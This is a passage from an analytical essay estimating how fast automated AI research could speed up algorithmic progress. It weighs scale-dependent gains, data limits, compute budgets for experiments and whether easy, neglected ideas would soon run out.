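If the remaining ideas were worth a thousandfold gain in efficiency and no doubling could take less than a month, the fast case would last 16 months instead of 13. With a minimum of three months per doubling, it would last 31. Eth and Davidson expect that companies could also shorten their training runs as algorithms improved.

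### Gains that appear only in larger runs

Some methods help more as training budgets grow, as the Transformer did, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't get those gains just by doing more research. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 multiplies capability by 100, but raising it further to 10,000 adds nothing. The better algorithms exist, but they only help in larger runs.

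This affects the estimates of r because they attribute all past progress to research, including the part that came from larger training runs. Forethought guesses that progress might be half as fast at constant compute, which would halve r and "very plausibly block" an explosion. Its earlier estimates for 2017 to 2025 support this guess. The gain at constant compute had about half as many doublings as the gain with growing budgets, since it was 155-fold, or about the square root of the larger gain.

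Halving r from 2 to 1 increases the time for the ten doublings from 13 months to 3.3 years, and halving it from 1.2 to 0.6 increases the time from two years to 57. This seems to me a stronger objection than the need for experiments, because it affects the gains themselves as well as the speed of finding them.

A counterargument is that automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work best at a fixed compute budget, which companies have had little reason to study. The figure of 155 also comes from a calculation that uses runs of 10^18 FLOP. A company automating its research today would start from runs millions of times larger, at which many scale-dependent methods already help.

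### Whether data would run short

Each generation of models has trained on more data than the last, and the supply of good text is limited. Forethought argues that this limit wouldn't stop the feedback, because better software lets models reach the same capability with less compute and data. Experiments can also reuse the same text, so running more of them doesn't require more data.

Its essay on data does accept that two shortages would slow progress. Current methods of improving data, such as filtering the web or paying experts, rely on skills people already have. To get data better than the best experts could provide, AI systems would have to create it themselves, which takes more thought and compute.

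Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, forum answers and code files, as well as the original paper. When AI systems invent its replacement, no such material will exist, so they may also be worse at using the new method than at using the Transformer.

Forethought thinks these handicaps apply about equally at every stage, so each step takes longer but progress still accelerates. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an explosion. In the model, making every doubling take 50% longer extends the 13 months at r = 2 to 20 months.

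But that conclusion assumes that r stays the same, and r is estimated from past progress, much of which came from better data. Data accounted for about two thirds of the doublings in Patel and Han's experiment on small models, but its true share could be quite different. At two thirds, an r of 2 would fall to about 0.7 if automated researchers could not keep improving data, which is the 18-year case.

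Automated researchers could probably keep improving training data to some extent. Choosing data suits agents because they can score each selection with short training runs. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that data for later training, such as reinforcement learning exercises, may be easier to keep producing and to automate.

### Which ideas automated researchers would find quickly

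Delayed discoveries show how much compute it takes to test different kinds of ideas. If a company devoted 100,000 H100 chips entirely to experiments, and each chip achieved about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as Meta's did when it trained Llama 3.1, the cluster would perform about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| Test | FLOP | Number the cluster could run |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute run of a small model | 10^17 | 28 million a day |
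| Run in which Kaplan's scaling error starts to matter | 10^21 | 2,900 a day |
| Experiments behind a typical 2024 innovation in Barnett's list | 1.2 × 10^23 | 24 a day |
| Run the size of GPT-4's | 2 × 10^25 | one a week |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | ten a year |

Small tests are limited by the supply of good ideas and careful analysis, and many more AI researchers would help. Tests at the scale of the largest models are limited by chips, and a hundred times as many researchers could only choose more wisely which ten runs to do.

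Methods that people missed through neglect mostly belong in the upper rows. Muon, better text extraction and normalization all needed only small experiments, and even the experiment that corrected Kaplan's rule would take this cluster about 20 minutes. Agents could also rerun old methods with proper tuning and repeat comparisons that used weak baselines, work that few people have the patience to do. Methods held back by compute would still have to wait for more chips. Past delays are therefore a reason to expect a fast start if they came mainly from neglect, but automation would change much less if they came mainly from limited compute.

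Automated researchers might also neglect ideas. Thousands of copies of one model would have learned from the same papers, so they may all share a mistaken assumption, as human developers did with Kaplan's rule.

Automated researchers could also exhaust the easy ideas quickly. METR compared an AI agent with human contestants on the nanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that human labour cost around $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is consistent with agents running out of easy improvements, but it was a single run.

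Progress could also stall early if agents improve only the parts of the work that can be scored reliably. If they nearly eliminated half of the training compute but couldn't reduce the rest, efficiency would improve by only a factor of 2.

To model a fast start followed by a slow continuation, suppose r is 2 while automated researchers work through neglected ideas and 0.7 afterwards. If neglected ideas supply five of the ten doublings, those five take 11 months and the other five take a little over two years. If they supply only three, the fast period lasts 9 months and the remaining seven doublings take more than nine years. We can't tell from past discoveries which of these splits is closer to the truth.
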